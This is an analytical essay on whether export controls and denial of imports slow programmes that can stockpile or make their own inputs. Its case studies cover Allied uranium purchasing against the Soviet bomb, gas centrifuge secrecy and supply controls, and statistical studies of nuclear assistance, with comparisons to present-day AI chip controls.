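# Does denying imports slow a programme that can make or stockpile its own inputs? Evidence from nuclear weapons, missiles, computers and AI chips

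## How denying an input can slow a programme, and how stockpiles and home production weaken it

An export control is a rule that forbids companies to sell an item abroad, or to certain foreign buyers, without a government licence. Governments have used export controls since the 1940s to slow other countries' nuclear weapons, missile and computer programmes. Since 2022 the United States has used them to restrict China's supply of AI chips, the processors that developers use to train and run AI models. Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer, told a US Senate committee in February 2023 that the US rules also cover re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. He said they apply to foreign as well as American firms, and to technology, software and some services as well as physical goods.

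Denial means refusing a programme an input that it would otherwise import. A government can do this by imposing a control or a general embargo, or by buying up the supply before a rival does. The input may be anything the programme consumes or needs for building, such as a metal, a component, a machine tool, fuel or computing power.

*Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* (2025), by the US diplomat Darrow Godeski Merton, quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's 1958 view that export controls should reduce another country's military strength by enough to justify their cost to the country imposing them. Controls that only delay a programme or worsen its product may do enough to meet that standard.

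### Four answers to denial

A programme that loses an import can draw on a stockpile, make the input at home, buy it illegally, or change a design or process to use a different input or less of the original. Most programmes combine these methods. A stockpile is available at once and requires no new skills, but it runs down. Home production can continue after the stockpile is gone, but it starts slowly because engineers have to learn a process that foreign suppliers may have refined over decades. The substitution time is the time from denial until home production meets the programme's need. Illegal purchases usually go through front companies and middlemen in third countries. The buyer pays more, often gets small lots without spare parts or technical service, and risks exposing the programme with every deal.

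Much of what historians know about these responses comes from Germany in the two world wars, a bias that the economic historian Mark Harrison acknowledges in *Economic Warfare* (2023). When the British blockade closed Germany's North Sea ports in 1914, German trade was rerouted through the Netherlands and Sweden, which was legal at the time. Factories made synthetic nitrates to replace imported natural ones, and flax, hemp and wood fibre replaced cotton. By 1917 German import volume had fallen to 40% of its pre-war level. Yet economic fighting power grew on all sides until 1917 or 1918, by which time widespread hunger in Germany showed that adaptation was near its limit.

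The economist Mançur Olson explained why such attacks on supply often disappoint. His best-known case, retold in a VoxEU column on his work, is the American bombing of the ball-bearing factories around Schweinfurt from August to October 1943. Those factories held about half of Germany's capacity, and planners thought bearings were essential to every tank and aircraft. The bombing had almost no effect on war production because many machines used ball bearings where plain ones would do. Manufacturers switched to plain bearings and kept the remaining ball bearings for the few uses that required them. Olson's general point was that only particular uses of a good are essential, not the good itself.

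He also cautioned that substitution works best in a rich economy, where any input has many inessential uses, and when the attacker interrupts only part of the supply. Germany's oil supply in 1944 met neither condition. Germany had lost access to Romania's oilfields, repeated bombing had pushed synthetic fuel output below consumption, and by December the army's plans for the Ardennes offensive relied on capturing Allied fuel.

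Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 is a more recent test. In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) conclude that market economies have a tremendous ability to adapt. But one of the main adjustments they document was buying gas from other countries, which is possible only while other suppliers are willing to sell. Export controls work best where few countries make the item and all of them agree to withhold it. Even then, a government can often take the input from civilian users and give it to the weapons programme, so the shortage falls on those users instead.

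### What denial can cost

The most obvious effect of denying an input is delay, though a late delivery does not always make a programme late. A project's finishing date depends on its critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another. A shortage that holds up a task outside that path does not delay the project until the task has used up its slack. *How to Optimally Interdict a Belligerent Project to Develop a Nuclear Weapon*, Eric Skroch's 2004 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, models a first-weapon project in this way. The project takes 260 weeks if undisturbed, and 340 if an opponent disrupts the best-chosen tasks without the builders' knowledge. If the builders can see what the opponent is doing and rearrange their work, it takes about 324 weeks, so adapting recovers roughly 16 of the 80 lost weeks, a fifth of the delay. These numbers are illustrative and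 do not describe an actual country, and the disruptions include sabotage and military attack as well as embargo.

Denial may limit a country to a handful of weapons without delaying the first one. It may also lower their quality or raise their price. Ludwig von Mises, in *Human Action*, defined *Ersatz*, the German word for a wartime substitute, as a good that is less suitable than the original, more expensive, or both. A better or cheaper replacement would be an ordinary innovation, and the denial would have helped its target.

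A programme that works around denial also takes resources from other uses. Germany recovered quickly in ball bearings, but rebuilding the plants in dispersed places drew capital and labour away from other work. The near-zero effect on war production therefore understates the harm the raids did. Similarly, Harrison notes that Germany built its synthetic oil industry before the war as insurance against a blockade. Such preparations take resources whether or not the blockade comes.

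For these reasons, a programme's eventual success is weak evidence that denial failed. It shows that the country eventually replaced the denied input, but not how long the programme went short, how good the home-made version was, or what else the country gave up to have it. Conversely, a three-year delay is worth little to the denying country if nothing that matters happens during those years.

### The arithmetic of a shortage

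A short calculation shows how stockpiles and home production work against denial. Suppose a programme needs a steady amount *c* of an input each year. At the moment of denial it holds a stockpile *S*, and home production at time *t* runs at a rate *h(t)*. Home production catches up with the need at time *T*, the substitution time. The total amount that the programme misses, *M*, is then

*M* = ∫₀ᵀ [*c* − *h(t)*] d*t* − *S*

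The programme's total shortfall is the gap between what it needs and what it makes at home, added up until the gap closes, minus its stockpile. A negative result means the stockpile covers the whole gap, so the programme has no shortfall.

Suppose a programme needs 100 units a year and has a stockpile of 150, while its annual home production starts at zero and rises steadily by 20 units each year.

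| Year after denial | Need | Home production | Drawn from stockpile | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| 5 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 500 | 250 | 150 | 100 |

The stockpile runs out after about 1.8 years, and home production meets the need after five. All the damage falls in the roughly three years between, when the programme goes short by 100 units, or one year's need. Without a stockpile, it would have gone short by 250. A study done after 18 months would find no effect, and by six years the programme would be self-sufficient.

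Small changes to the assumptions change the result a lot. If home production climbs by 40 units a year instead of 20, the total gap halves to 125 units and the stockpile covers all of it. If the programme redesigns its product to use a tenth less of the input, the missing amount falls from 100 units to about 53. Smuggling has a larger effect than its volume suggests. An illegal supply of 20 units a year, a fifth of the need, cuts the missing amount from 100 to 10, because it fills part of the gap every year and closes the gap sooner. Together, these measures can cancel the effect of a denial that would have badly hurt a programme relying on only one of them.

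This implicitly assumes that home-made and imported components are of equal quality. If it takes two home-made components to do the work of one import, home production replaces only half as many imports, and substitution takes correspondingly longer.

### Fixed thresholds, continuous consumption and moving frontiers

What 100 missing units mean depends on what the programme is for.

Some goals are fixed thresholds, which require a set amount of an input once. The material for a first nuclear bomb is the standard example. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, estimates that a state might make a device from about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or about 8 kilograms of plutonium. James Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* (2016), reports that some experts think less would do. Either way, the amount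 does not rise when other countries build more bombs. Denying the input can only delay a programme in reaching a fixed threshold. Suppose the programme in the table needs 500 units in all, and its home production levels off at 100 a year. With denial, it finishes in six years instead of five. If it needed only 150 units, the stockpile alone would be enough and denial would not delay it.

Continuous consumption uses up an input at a steady rate, as an army does when it fires missiles month after month. If a factory delivers fewer missiles this spring, fewer reach the battlefield, and extra production two years later may come after the war has ended. The programme in the table would lose none of its supply in an 18-month war, but a fifth of it in a five-year war.

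A moving frontier is a goal of keeping up with rivals whose own use of the input keeps growing. Computing power for AI is the clearest present case. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the AI chips added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. If a country's need grows at the present rate, a stockpile equal to one year's need covers 40% of the next year's need, 16% of the need in the year after that and about 6% in the third year. Unlike fuel or missiles, installed chips keep working, so the country keeps the computing power it already has but falls behind rivals that keep adding more.

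Home production also has to keep up with a growing need. Suppose the need grows 2.5-fold a year and domestic factories meet a fifth of it in the first year. If they double their output every year, they meet only 16% of the need in the second year and 13% in the third. Starting from the same fifth, they would take almost nine years to meet the whole need if they tripled their output every year, and about three and a half if they quadrupled it. A report of fast-rising home production is therefore of little use until it is compared with the growth of the need.

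The need also depends on whom the programme is trying to match, because a leading developer can grow faster than the market. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a one-year stock would cover a quarter of the next year's need and a sixteenth of the following year's. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown a little over threefold a year. Growth rates also depend on what is measured. A November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI chips* collection estimated that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips also move data faster.

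The same input can serve different kinds of goal. A government that wants to run one particular military system needs a fixed number of chips, and a modest stockpile may be enough. The same stockpile keeps a company that wants the best model in the world competitive for only a year or two, because the standard it has to beat keeps rising. Much disagreement over whether chip controls work comes from people having different goals in mind.

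### The comparison that nobody can observe

Measuring how much denial slowed a programme would require comparing the same programme with and without it. Historians can observe only one course of events, in which controls were one influence among several. In a 1986 report cited by Merton, the CIA put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind the American one, but judged export controls only "possibly" a factor and gave more weight to Soviet failings in production and management. Acton writes that tighter controls after 1991 "almost certainly helped to slow" the secret nuclear programmes discovered since. This is an informed judgement, but he doesn't estimate the delay in years, and he adds that controls weaken as more countries learn to make the parts themselves.

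Denying imports can also increase home production. The formula above takes *h(t)* as given, but a cut-off gives domestic manufacturers a protected market and their government a reason to pay for factories. This effect is disputed in the case of AI. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the view that overly strict controls encourage competing technologies that may surpass the American ones, but objects that those who want to export freely ignore the risks of their own approach. Settling the question in any one case requires knowing how much home production there would have been with imports still available. Denial may greatly speed up home production in a programme that had been content to import, but add little in one that had already decided to become self-sufficient.

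Advance notice also makes the effect of denial harder to measure. Governments debate controls in public and introduce them in stages, so buyers who expect to be cut off stock up early, as Chinese firms did with the memory that AI chips need. Imports then surge before the rule and collapse after it. While the programme is still using that stock, comparing trade before and after the rule exaggerates the effect, and comparing the programme's output over the same months understates it. If a country fears an embargo and starts building its own plants years ahead, some of the expense caused by denial comes before any imports are denied.

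The usable evidence is therefore indirect: a programme's results compared with its own dated plans, the performance of home-made parts compared with the imports they replaced, black-market prices, and the progress of similar programmes that kept their foreign suppliers. None of these supplies the missing comparison. A dated plan may have been unrealistic from the start, and a programme may have kept its foreign suppliers because nobody thought it was dangerous.

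## The American and British attempt to buy up the world's uranium, 1944–1949

While the United States and Britain were building the first atomic bombs, they also tried to control the uranium any other country would need to build one. Before the war, uranium had few uses beyond a yellow pigment. The historian Michael Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that hardly anyone had prospected for it and most people thought it rare. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), he wanted to secure ore for his own project and keep it from other countries, above all the Soviet Union.

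To find the ore, Groves's staff went through tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries. This survey was code-named the Murray Hill Area Project. In June 1944 the American and British governments set up the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy what the survey found. The Manhattan Project moved the money through Groves's personal bank account to hide the spending from Congress. According to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, he had deposited $37.5 million for the Trust by 1947, and the Trust bought 1,560 tons of oxide ore from the Belgian Congo in 1944 alone. Belgium granted exclusive rights to the output of the Congo's Shinkolobwe mine. In 1945 the Brazilian and Dutch governments agreed to keep their uranium from the Soviet Union, along with their thorium, a metal that reactors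 can turn into another bomb material.

### What the 97% measured

Groves reported the results to Robert Patterson, the US Secretary of War, in a letter of 3 December 1945, which the State Department later published as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945). He wrote that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of the uranium output of the countries then producing it. His estimates showed that the Trust's position was much weaker in large low-grade deposits.

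| Uranium source | Trust countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
| Lower-grade deposits that companies could soon mine commercially | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
| Low-grade deposits that might be developed in ten years or more, ignoring cost | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Soviet Union and Argentina) |

The last row did not worry Groves much. He thought Soviet ore was far inferior and probably out of reach "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". He warned that his figures were rough and that complete control of the world's uranium was impossible. He assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. By then, Soviet search teams had already collected about 300 tons of uranium compounds in Germany. Ten days before the letter, Czechoslovakia had signed a secret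 treaty that made the Soviet Union the only buyer of its uranium.

### How far the forecasts missed

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Gordin and the CIA historian Donald Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, collected earlier forecasts of when this would happen, and almost all of them predicted a later date.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Expected date of first Soviet bomb | Too late by |
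|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves, assuming normal peacetime effort | 1952–1955 | 3–6 years |
| November 1945 | Groves, assuming complete secrecy | 1960–1965, "more likely the latter" | 11–16 years |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | About 1951 | About 2 years |
| October 1946 | US intelligence | 1950–1953 | Up to 4 years |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 | 16 months |
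| July 1948 | CIA | "Most probable" mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years |

On 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet nuclear test, the CIA repeated its estimate of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb. Steury points out that the American estimate had become more precise but less accurate over three years of further analysis.

Groves based his twenty-year estimate mainly on a low opinion of Soviet industry. He cited the ruined economy and the quality of Soviet engineers and scientists, and in 1948 he still told the *Saturday Evening Post* that the country lacked the precision industry and skill to match the Manhattan Project. Gordin argues that Groves was right about the obstacles but failed to account for Stalin, who could divert resources from an impoverished population by force and strip Central and Eastern Europe of chemical plants. Groves also seems to have ignored espionage, though he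 knew more than anyone about the Soviet agents in his project. CIA analysts believed until at least 1950 that the spying had not helped the Soviet programme.

The British forecast, which rested mainly on the limited supply of uranium, was off by 16 months. If that is a fair guide, misjudging the uranium supply explains an error of a year or two, and misjudging Soviet engineering and government explains the extra decade in Groves's longest forecast.

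The uranium estimate did further harm at the CIA, where analysts used it to dismiss better evidence. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making 500 kilograms of distilled calcium a day. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Henry Lowenhaupt recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, his first-hand account published by the CIA, that German metallurgists had used calcium during the war to turn uranium oxide into metal. Analysts calculated that this much calcium could produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and that the Soviet Union seemed to be building two plutonium reactors. But they had estimated from geology that it had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. They trusted that estimate over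 the calcium evidence and concluded in June 1947 that the Soviet programme could run at most a very small pilot reactor.

The calcium figure overstated output, but it was still the better guide to what the Soviet government was preparing to do. Sixty tons a month equals 720 a year, about four times what the mines of Central Asia and Saxony together yielded in 1947.

After the test Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, blamed estimates of Soviet ore that rested entirely on pre-war geology. Steury sees a more general failure to put the evidence together, and a CIA memorandum from the year before the test, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), supports him. In it the agency told President Truman that it had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves. It raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviet Union could make, but left the most probable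 date of the first one at mid-1953. So by then the date depended mostly on other assumptions, including that the Soviet programme would take at least as long as the American one and that Western restrictions on equipment exports were holding up Soviet plants. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, similarly finds that analysts were largely guessing at what the Soviet Union could do, with little information from inside the country.

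### Where the Soviet uranium came from

The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which a reactor makes from natural uranium. According to Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, asked for 200 tons of pure uranium metal. About 50 tons were for an experimental reactor and 150 for a larger one that would produce the plutonium. The programme therefore needed a fixed amount of uranium before it could make its first bomb. In May 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide.

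The Soviet project's first large supply of uranium came from Germany. American troops had removed most of the German stock, about 1,200 tons of ore, from a salt mine near Stassfurt before the area passed to Soviet control. Soviet physicists found nearly 100 tons of oxide at a bombed factory in Oranienburg. Two of them, Yulii Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, then found over 100 tons more in barrels at a leather tannery in Neustadt. In 1946 Kurchatov put the total at 300 tons of oxide and other compounds. This uranium fuelled the first Soviet reactor, F-1, which started on 25 December 1946, and part of the production reactor that followed (Rider Institute, 2024). Khariton later said that Kurchatov believed the find had saved the project a year.

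Mining took longer to build up. The table combines Medvedev's figures for the Soviet mines in Central Asia with figures for Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany. The 1946 figure for Saxony comes from the mining company Wismut, and the later ones come from *Wismut region, Germany*, an account of the district and its miners.

| Year | Central Asian ore processed (tons) | Concentrate made from it (tons) | Uranium from Saxony (tons) |
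|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | About 10,000 | 7 | – |
| 1946 | 35,000 | – | 17 |
| 1947 | 176,000 | 66 | 145 |
| 1948 | – | About 130 | – |
| 1950 | Over 600,000 | – | Over 1,000 |

(A dash means no figure.)

The mills made 66 tons of concentrate in 1947, enough for almost 25 tons of metal, and had to process about 7,000 tons of rock for every ton of uranium. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) reports that even before the war, Soviet uranium cost ten times as much to extract as any other metal. Some deposits were hundreds of kilometres from the mill, and donkeys carried the ore along mountain paths in loads of 75 to 100 kilograms.

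Few people would do this work voluntarily. At the end of 1944 the whole Soviet uranium industry employed about 500 people. That December Stalin transferred it to the NKVD, the secret police, which ran the labour camps. The NKVD sent convicts with experience of mining or chemistry to work there, along with Crimean Tatars it had deported. By 1950 the Central Asian combine had 18,000 workers, 7,210 of them prisoners.

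In Czechoslovakia, the Red Army occupied the old mines at Jáchymov in August 1945, and the secret treaty followed in November. Zeman, in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, counts 3,563 German prisoners of war among the 7,966 employees there in 1948. Convicts began to arrive in March 1949, and by January 1950 there were 3,980, about two in five of them political prisoners. An informant told the CIA that miners at one Czechoslovak uranium mine in 1947 had no protective clothing and each had to fill seven cars with rock in an eight-hour shift.

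Saxony became the largest source. Wismut, the mining company the Soviet military ran there, had about 10,000 workers at the end of 1946 and 100,000 two years later. By the company's count, this peaked at around 200,000 in 1950–51. At first labour offices conscripted many of the workers, and people who refused could lose their unemployment benefit and better rations. More than 40,000 people worked there under compulsion, according to *Wismut region, Germany*. From 1949 high pay and extra food attracted enough volunteers that the company largely stopped conscripting workers. Wismut acknowledges in *The wild years* that working conditions were poor and the mining was destructive in this period. Over the life of the mines, at least 20,000 miners fell ill with or died of lung disease caused by dust and radiation.

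### How much time the shortage cost

Historians broadly agree that a lack of uranium slowed the Soviet programme. Gordin counts it among the main causes of delay, and Mellor writes that it stalled progress in the first years after the war. The strongest evidence is that Kurchatov had seven tons of uranium in May 1945, and the F-1 reactor needed 46. Soviet physicists had been working on the theory since the middle of the war, but they could not have started the reactor without more uranium.

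The production figures allow a rough estimate of how much longer the Soviet bomb would have taken without German and Czechoslovak uranium. Central Asian ore had yielded perhaps 35 tons of metal by the end of 1947 and 85 by the end of 1948. That ore alone would have filled the F-1 reactor during 1948, more than a year late. If output rose steadily from 1948 to 1950, it would have supplied the full 200 tons only in the second half of 1950. The production reactor started in June 1948, and the bomb test came 14 months later. With the same 14-month interval, a Soviet Union confined to its own ore would have tested its bomb in late 1951, about two years later than it did. The delay might have been shorter, since the NKVD would presumably have expanded the Central Asian mines faster if it had had no others.

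Central Asia and Saxony together had produced nearly 200 tons of uranium by the end of 1947, not counting the captured stock or any Czechoslovak ore. The captured uranium was valuable mainly because it was available in 1945 and 1946, when the mines were delivering almost nothing. It is therefore plausible that it saved a year on the F-1 reactor, but less certain that it saved a year on the bomb. The Soviets also had to turn the uranium into pure metal, and the CIA later judged that captured German specialists had probably sped up that step by six to twelve months.

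The Trust caused only part of the delay. The Soviet government had downgraded its best uranium mine in 1941 and did little to expand production until late 1944. The Trust's contracts mattered more after August 1945, when Stalin made the bomb a priority and would have bought Congolese ore if it had been for sale. The removal of the Stassfurt stock may have delayed the Soviet programme as much as any of those contracts, because Soviet troops would soon have found that ore.

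Soviet leaders also kept to their schedule by exposing workers to dangerous levels of radiation. In January 1949 corrosion forced them to shut down the production reactor. The safe course was to drop the fuel into a pool of water and load fresh uranium, but Medvedev reports that there was not enough for a second load. Staff and thousands of prisoners instead pulled out about 39,000 highly radioactive fuel blocks and sorted them by hand so that the undamaged ones could be reused. The work took 39 days. Kurchatov took part and received a damaging dose of radiation. Nobody knows how many of the prisoners died. The bomb was ready seven months after the shutdown.

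The shortage affected the size of the Soviet arsenal for much longer. At the start of 1953 almost half the uranium going into new Soviet reactors still came from Czechoslovakia and East Germany. Soviet geologists did not find a rich deposit at home until 1963, and mining there began in 1968. Mellor argues that the Soviet Union could match the American arsenal in the 1970s only because of this deposit, though a programme of that size also depended on much besides ore.

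### Poor ore at a higher price

The United States went through a similar change. It had relied on rich ore from the Congo and Canada because its own ore, on the Colorado Plateau, held only four or five pounds of uranium oxide per ton and was expensive to process. In December 1949 Carroll Wilson, general manager of the US Atomic Energy Commission, announced that his staff had developed ways to use it. *United States Overcomes Problem of Raw Materials for Its Atomic Projects* (Otago Daily Times, 1949) reports him saying that the country could keep making bombs from American ore alone if war cut off the foreign mines. By 1960, 25 mills in nine western states were processing 22,000 tons of ore a day.

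In 1945 Groves classed both American and Soviet ore as deposits that might be worth developing in ten years or more, regardless of cost. Both countries were using these deposits within four years. His 97% figure was a share of mine output when uranium had almost no market. Such a share gives little control over an input if poorer sources can be used at a higher price. The Soviet government accepted the higher price and relied heavily on forced labour. By Groves's own estimate, the Trust's countries held about a third of the low-grade ore that became worth mining on those terms.

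## Gas centrifuges: about twenty programmes and the dispute over supply controls

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the fissile isotope uranium-235, and a uranium bomb needs a far higher share. Raising that share, which is called enrichment, took an enormous effort in the 1940s. The American plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered 44 acres and employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. These figures come from an article by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). By contrast, Kemp writes, a few dozen people could build a plant of gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that also enrich uranium, and it would fit in a school cafeteria.

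Once small plants became possible, a government that wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had to deny other countries the centrifuge, its parts and the knowledge of how to make it.

### Secrecy among allies, 1954–1961

In 1954 Brazil tried to buy three small centrifuges from a firm in West Germany, which the Allies still occupied. The US State Department considered the sale "contrary to U.S. interests", and the Allies' security board refused it in November. Brazil got its machines a few years later, when West Germany could decide for itself. An American official then described them as slightly obsolete and saw no particular danger that Brazil could develop them into a weapons plant. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) reconstructs the episode from declassified documents.

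American officials became much more worried in 1960. By then Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, had reproduced the Soviet machine at the University of Virginia. It was far simpler than the designs American and West German engineers had been working on. That February, staff of the US Atomic Energy Commission told other agencies that about 20 countries could master the technology. The same month, Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge for the Commission, reported that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant for a few weapons. The National Security Archive (2012) published Union Carbide's study and a summary of the company's revised 1964 estimates.

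| Type of country | Union Carbide's examples | Time needed, 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without knowledge of American work | 1964 estimate, with that knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Could not do it alone | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

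The 1964 figures are in effect an official estimate that secrecy would delay an industrial country by three years and an intermediate one by two, and that a non-industrial country would fail without help. Intermediate countries would also have to import some equipment whether or not they knew about the American work.

John McCone, the Commission's chairman, told a congressional committee that controlling the secret "might be an almost entirely impossible thing" but was "worth trying". In July 1960 American officials visited Bonn, The Hague and London to ask for secrecy. The West Germans worried that secret research would look like a bomb programme, and were furious when a trade newsletter reported the confidential talks a few weeks later. They nevertheless announced in October that they would classify new centrifuge work. The Dutch did the same early in 1961, and the British already had.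 According to Burr, only 495 Americans had held a clearance for centrifuge information by late 1966, compared with 20,000 for the older enrichment method used at Oak Ridge.

But the American government had itself published Zippe's reports between 1958 and 1960. Kemp tells this story in his chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), a collection of essays on nuclear power and weapons. New programmes started in Israel and France around 1960, in China in 1961 and in Australia in 1965. Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil followed in the 1970s. Almost all of them worked from the published reports. The allied agreement covered later improvements, which mattered for a competitive commercial plant but much less for a country's first few bombs.

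### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

After India's nuclear test in 1974, seven countries that exported nuclear technology began meeting in London to agree on common rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 they published guidelines listing nuclear goods that members would export only under international inspection and other conditions. Members also promised restraint in selling enrichment plants. Each government applies the guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export licences, and the group decides by consensus. Kemp's chapter points out that such groups are hard to form because the last supplier to join can meanwhile sell to everyone the others refuse.

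The 1978 list covered goods made specially for nuclear use, so a programme could still buy dual-use goods, the ordinary industrial machines, materials and electronics that also have nuclear uses. In 1991 inspectors in Iraq uncovered a large weapons programme that had bought heavily from Western companies, and in 1992 the group adopted a second set of guidelines for dual-use goods. Pakistan had built its enrichment plant by then and Iraq had done nearly all its buying, so neither case can show how well the 1992 rules work.

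Many governments have since added "catch-all" rules, which let officials block the sale of any item they have reason to think will go to a weapons programme. These rules can cover the everyday goods that a simple centrifuge programme buys, but they work only if officials already suspect the buyer, and Kemp argues that they often will not. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of the Soviet plants only 34 years later, when Russia disclosed them.

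### Kemp's survey of centrifuge programmes

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) makes the fullest case against relying on supply controls, drawing on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with Kemp, gives the number as 21 programmes. Kemp and his colleagues interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He also used formerly secret American and British government studies.

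Kemp's chapter lists the twenty countries:

- In Europe and North America: France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, the Soviet Union, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.
- Elsewhere: Australia, Brazil, China, India, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Japan, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa.

Seventeen of them began with small, simple machines of a type that export controls do not effectively restrict. Fourteen developed these machines without foreign assistance to a standard suitable for making weapons. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives thirteen in his commentary on the article (Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*), but the difference does not affect the argument.

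The programmes were small. The American and British ones both started in 1960 with engineers who knew essentially nothing about centrifuges, had modest educations and used basic workshop equipment. Neither had more than 15 technical staff, and both had a design ready for mass production after about 15 months. The British then hired unskilled workers, including "milkmen", to make parts for a pilot plant. Australia's programme was the slowest of the independent ones. It began with three people, never had more than six, and took almost six years to get a small group of machines working together. Programmes with known dates took an average of 25 months to develop a basic machine for mass production, with a typical spread of 11 months either way.

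Kemp estimates that a small firm with a few dozen people could build a plant able to supply about one bomb a year. In the article he puts the cost at as little as $20 million in 2014. In the chapter he calculates that the centrifuges might cost less than $10 million, and says that buildings, piping and control systems could cost more than the machines. He bases the centrifuge figure on a price that a West German company quoted in 1959, adjusted for inflation. That is weak evidence for what an inexperienced state would spend today. The estimate also leaves out the cost of failed attempts, such as Iraq's in the 1980s, which cost roughly a billion dollars and produced almost nothing.

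Kemp concludes that technology was once a real barrier, but that the barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. The centrifuge stayed the same while the tools, published knowledge and engineering skills available to ordinary countries improved. He therefore thinks governments should put more effort into addressing the reasons countries want nuclear weapons, such as fear of a stronger neighbour or the wish for status. He would still keep the controls, and Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he considers them useful against more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. The controls can also make things worse for a government that is already bad at running research.

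The survey uses "without foreign assistance" to mean only that no other country or smuggler directly supplied a design or parts. Most of the engineers still had Zippe's reports, the United States passed the technology to Britain in 1960, and Israeli students learned centrifuge physics from American experts in the 1970s and 1980s. Many of the countries on the list, such as Sweden, Japan and West Germany, also had strong engineering industries at the time. Their success shows that the machine is not very hard to make, but it is only indirect evidence about a poor country today.

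Kemp also describes his twenty countries as ones that succeeded in acquiring centrifuges, although they include Libya, whose programme he says in a note was never successful. A country that tried in secret and gave up would probably not be among them, so the survey cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

### Kroenig's statistics on foreign help

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig reached what looks like the opposite conclusion five years earlier. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), he asked whether countries that receive sensitive nuclear assistance are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He counted three kinds of assistance from a capable supplier state: help with designing or building a weapon, supply of a significant amount of weapons-grade material, and help with building a plant to make such material. He left out research reactors, power stations and scientific exchanges. He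 required at least two sources for each case and found twelve recipients.

His data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, with one entry per country per year, or 5,901 in all. He used a hazard model, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the chance that a country without nuclear weapons will acquire them in a given year. He also included wealth, industry, military rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers, democracy and trade in the model.

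| Comparison | Chance of acquiring weapons, with help compared to without |
|---|---|
| All countries | About 8 times as high |
| Only the 18 countries that had a weapons programme | About 4 times as high |
| Recipients matched with similar countries that got no help | More than 13 times as high |

One objection is that suppliers chose countries that were already likely to build a bomb. To help address this, Kroenig matched each year of a country that had received help with a year of a similar country that had not, and the estimated effect of help grew. He also removed China, Israel and Pakistan one at a time, and the result held each time.

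The direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size is uncertain because these estimates rest on few cases. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in this period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive help. The other nine recipients had no weapons by 2000. For all countries, the standard error that Kroenig reports implies that recipients were plausibly between about 2 and 28 times as likely as other countries to acquire weapons. Among countries with a weapons programme, the range runs from barely any effect to about 17 times as likely.

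The coding is also debatable. Kroenig's table lists Egypt as receiving French help with plutonium in 1980, but his discussion of individual cases presents Egypt as failing because it could not get substantial help. His data count assistance from states, so Iraq's entry lists only Italian help with plutonium and omits the German engineers who privately helped Iraq with centrifuges.

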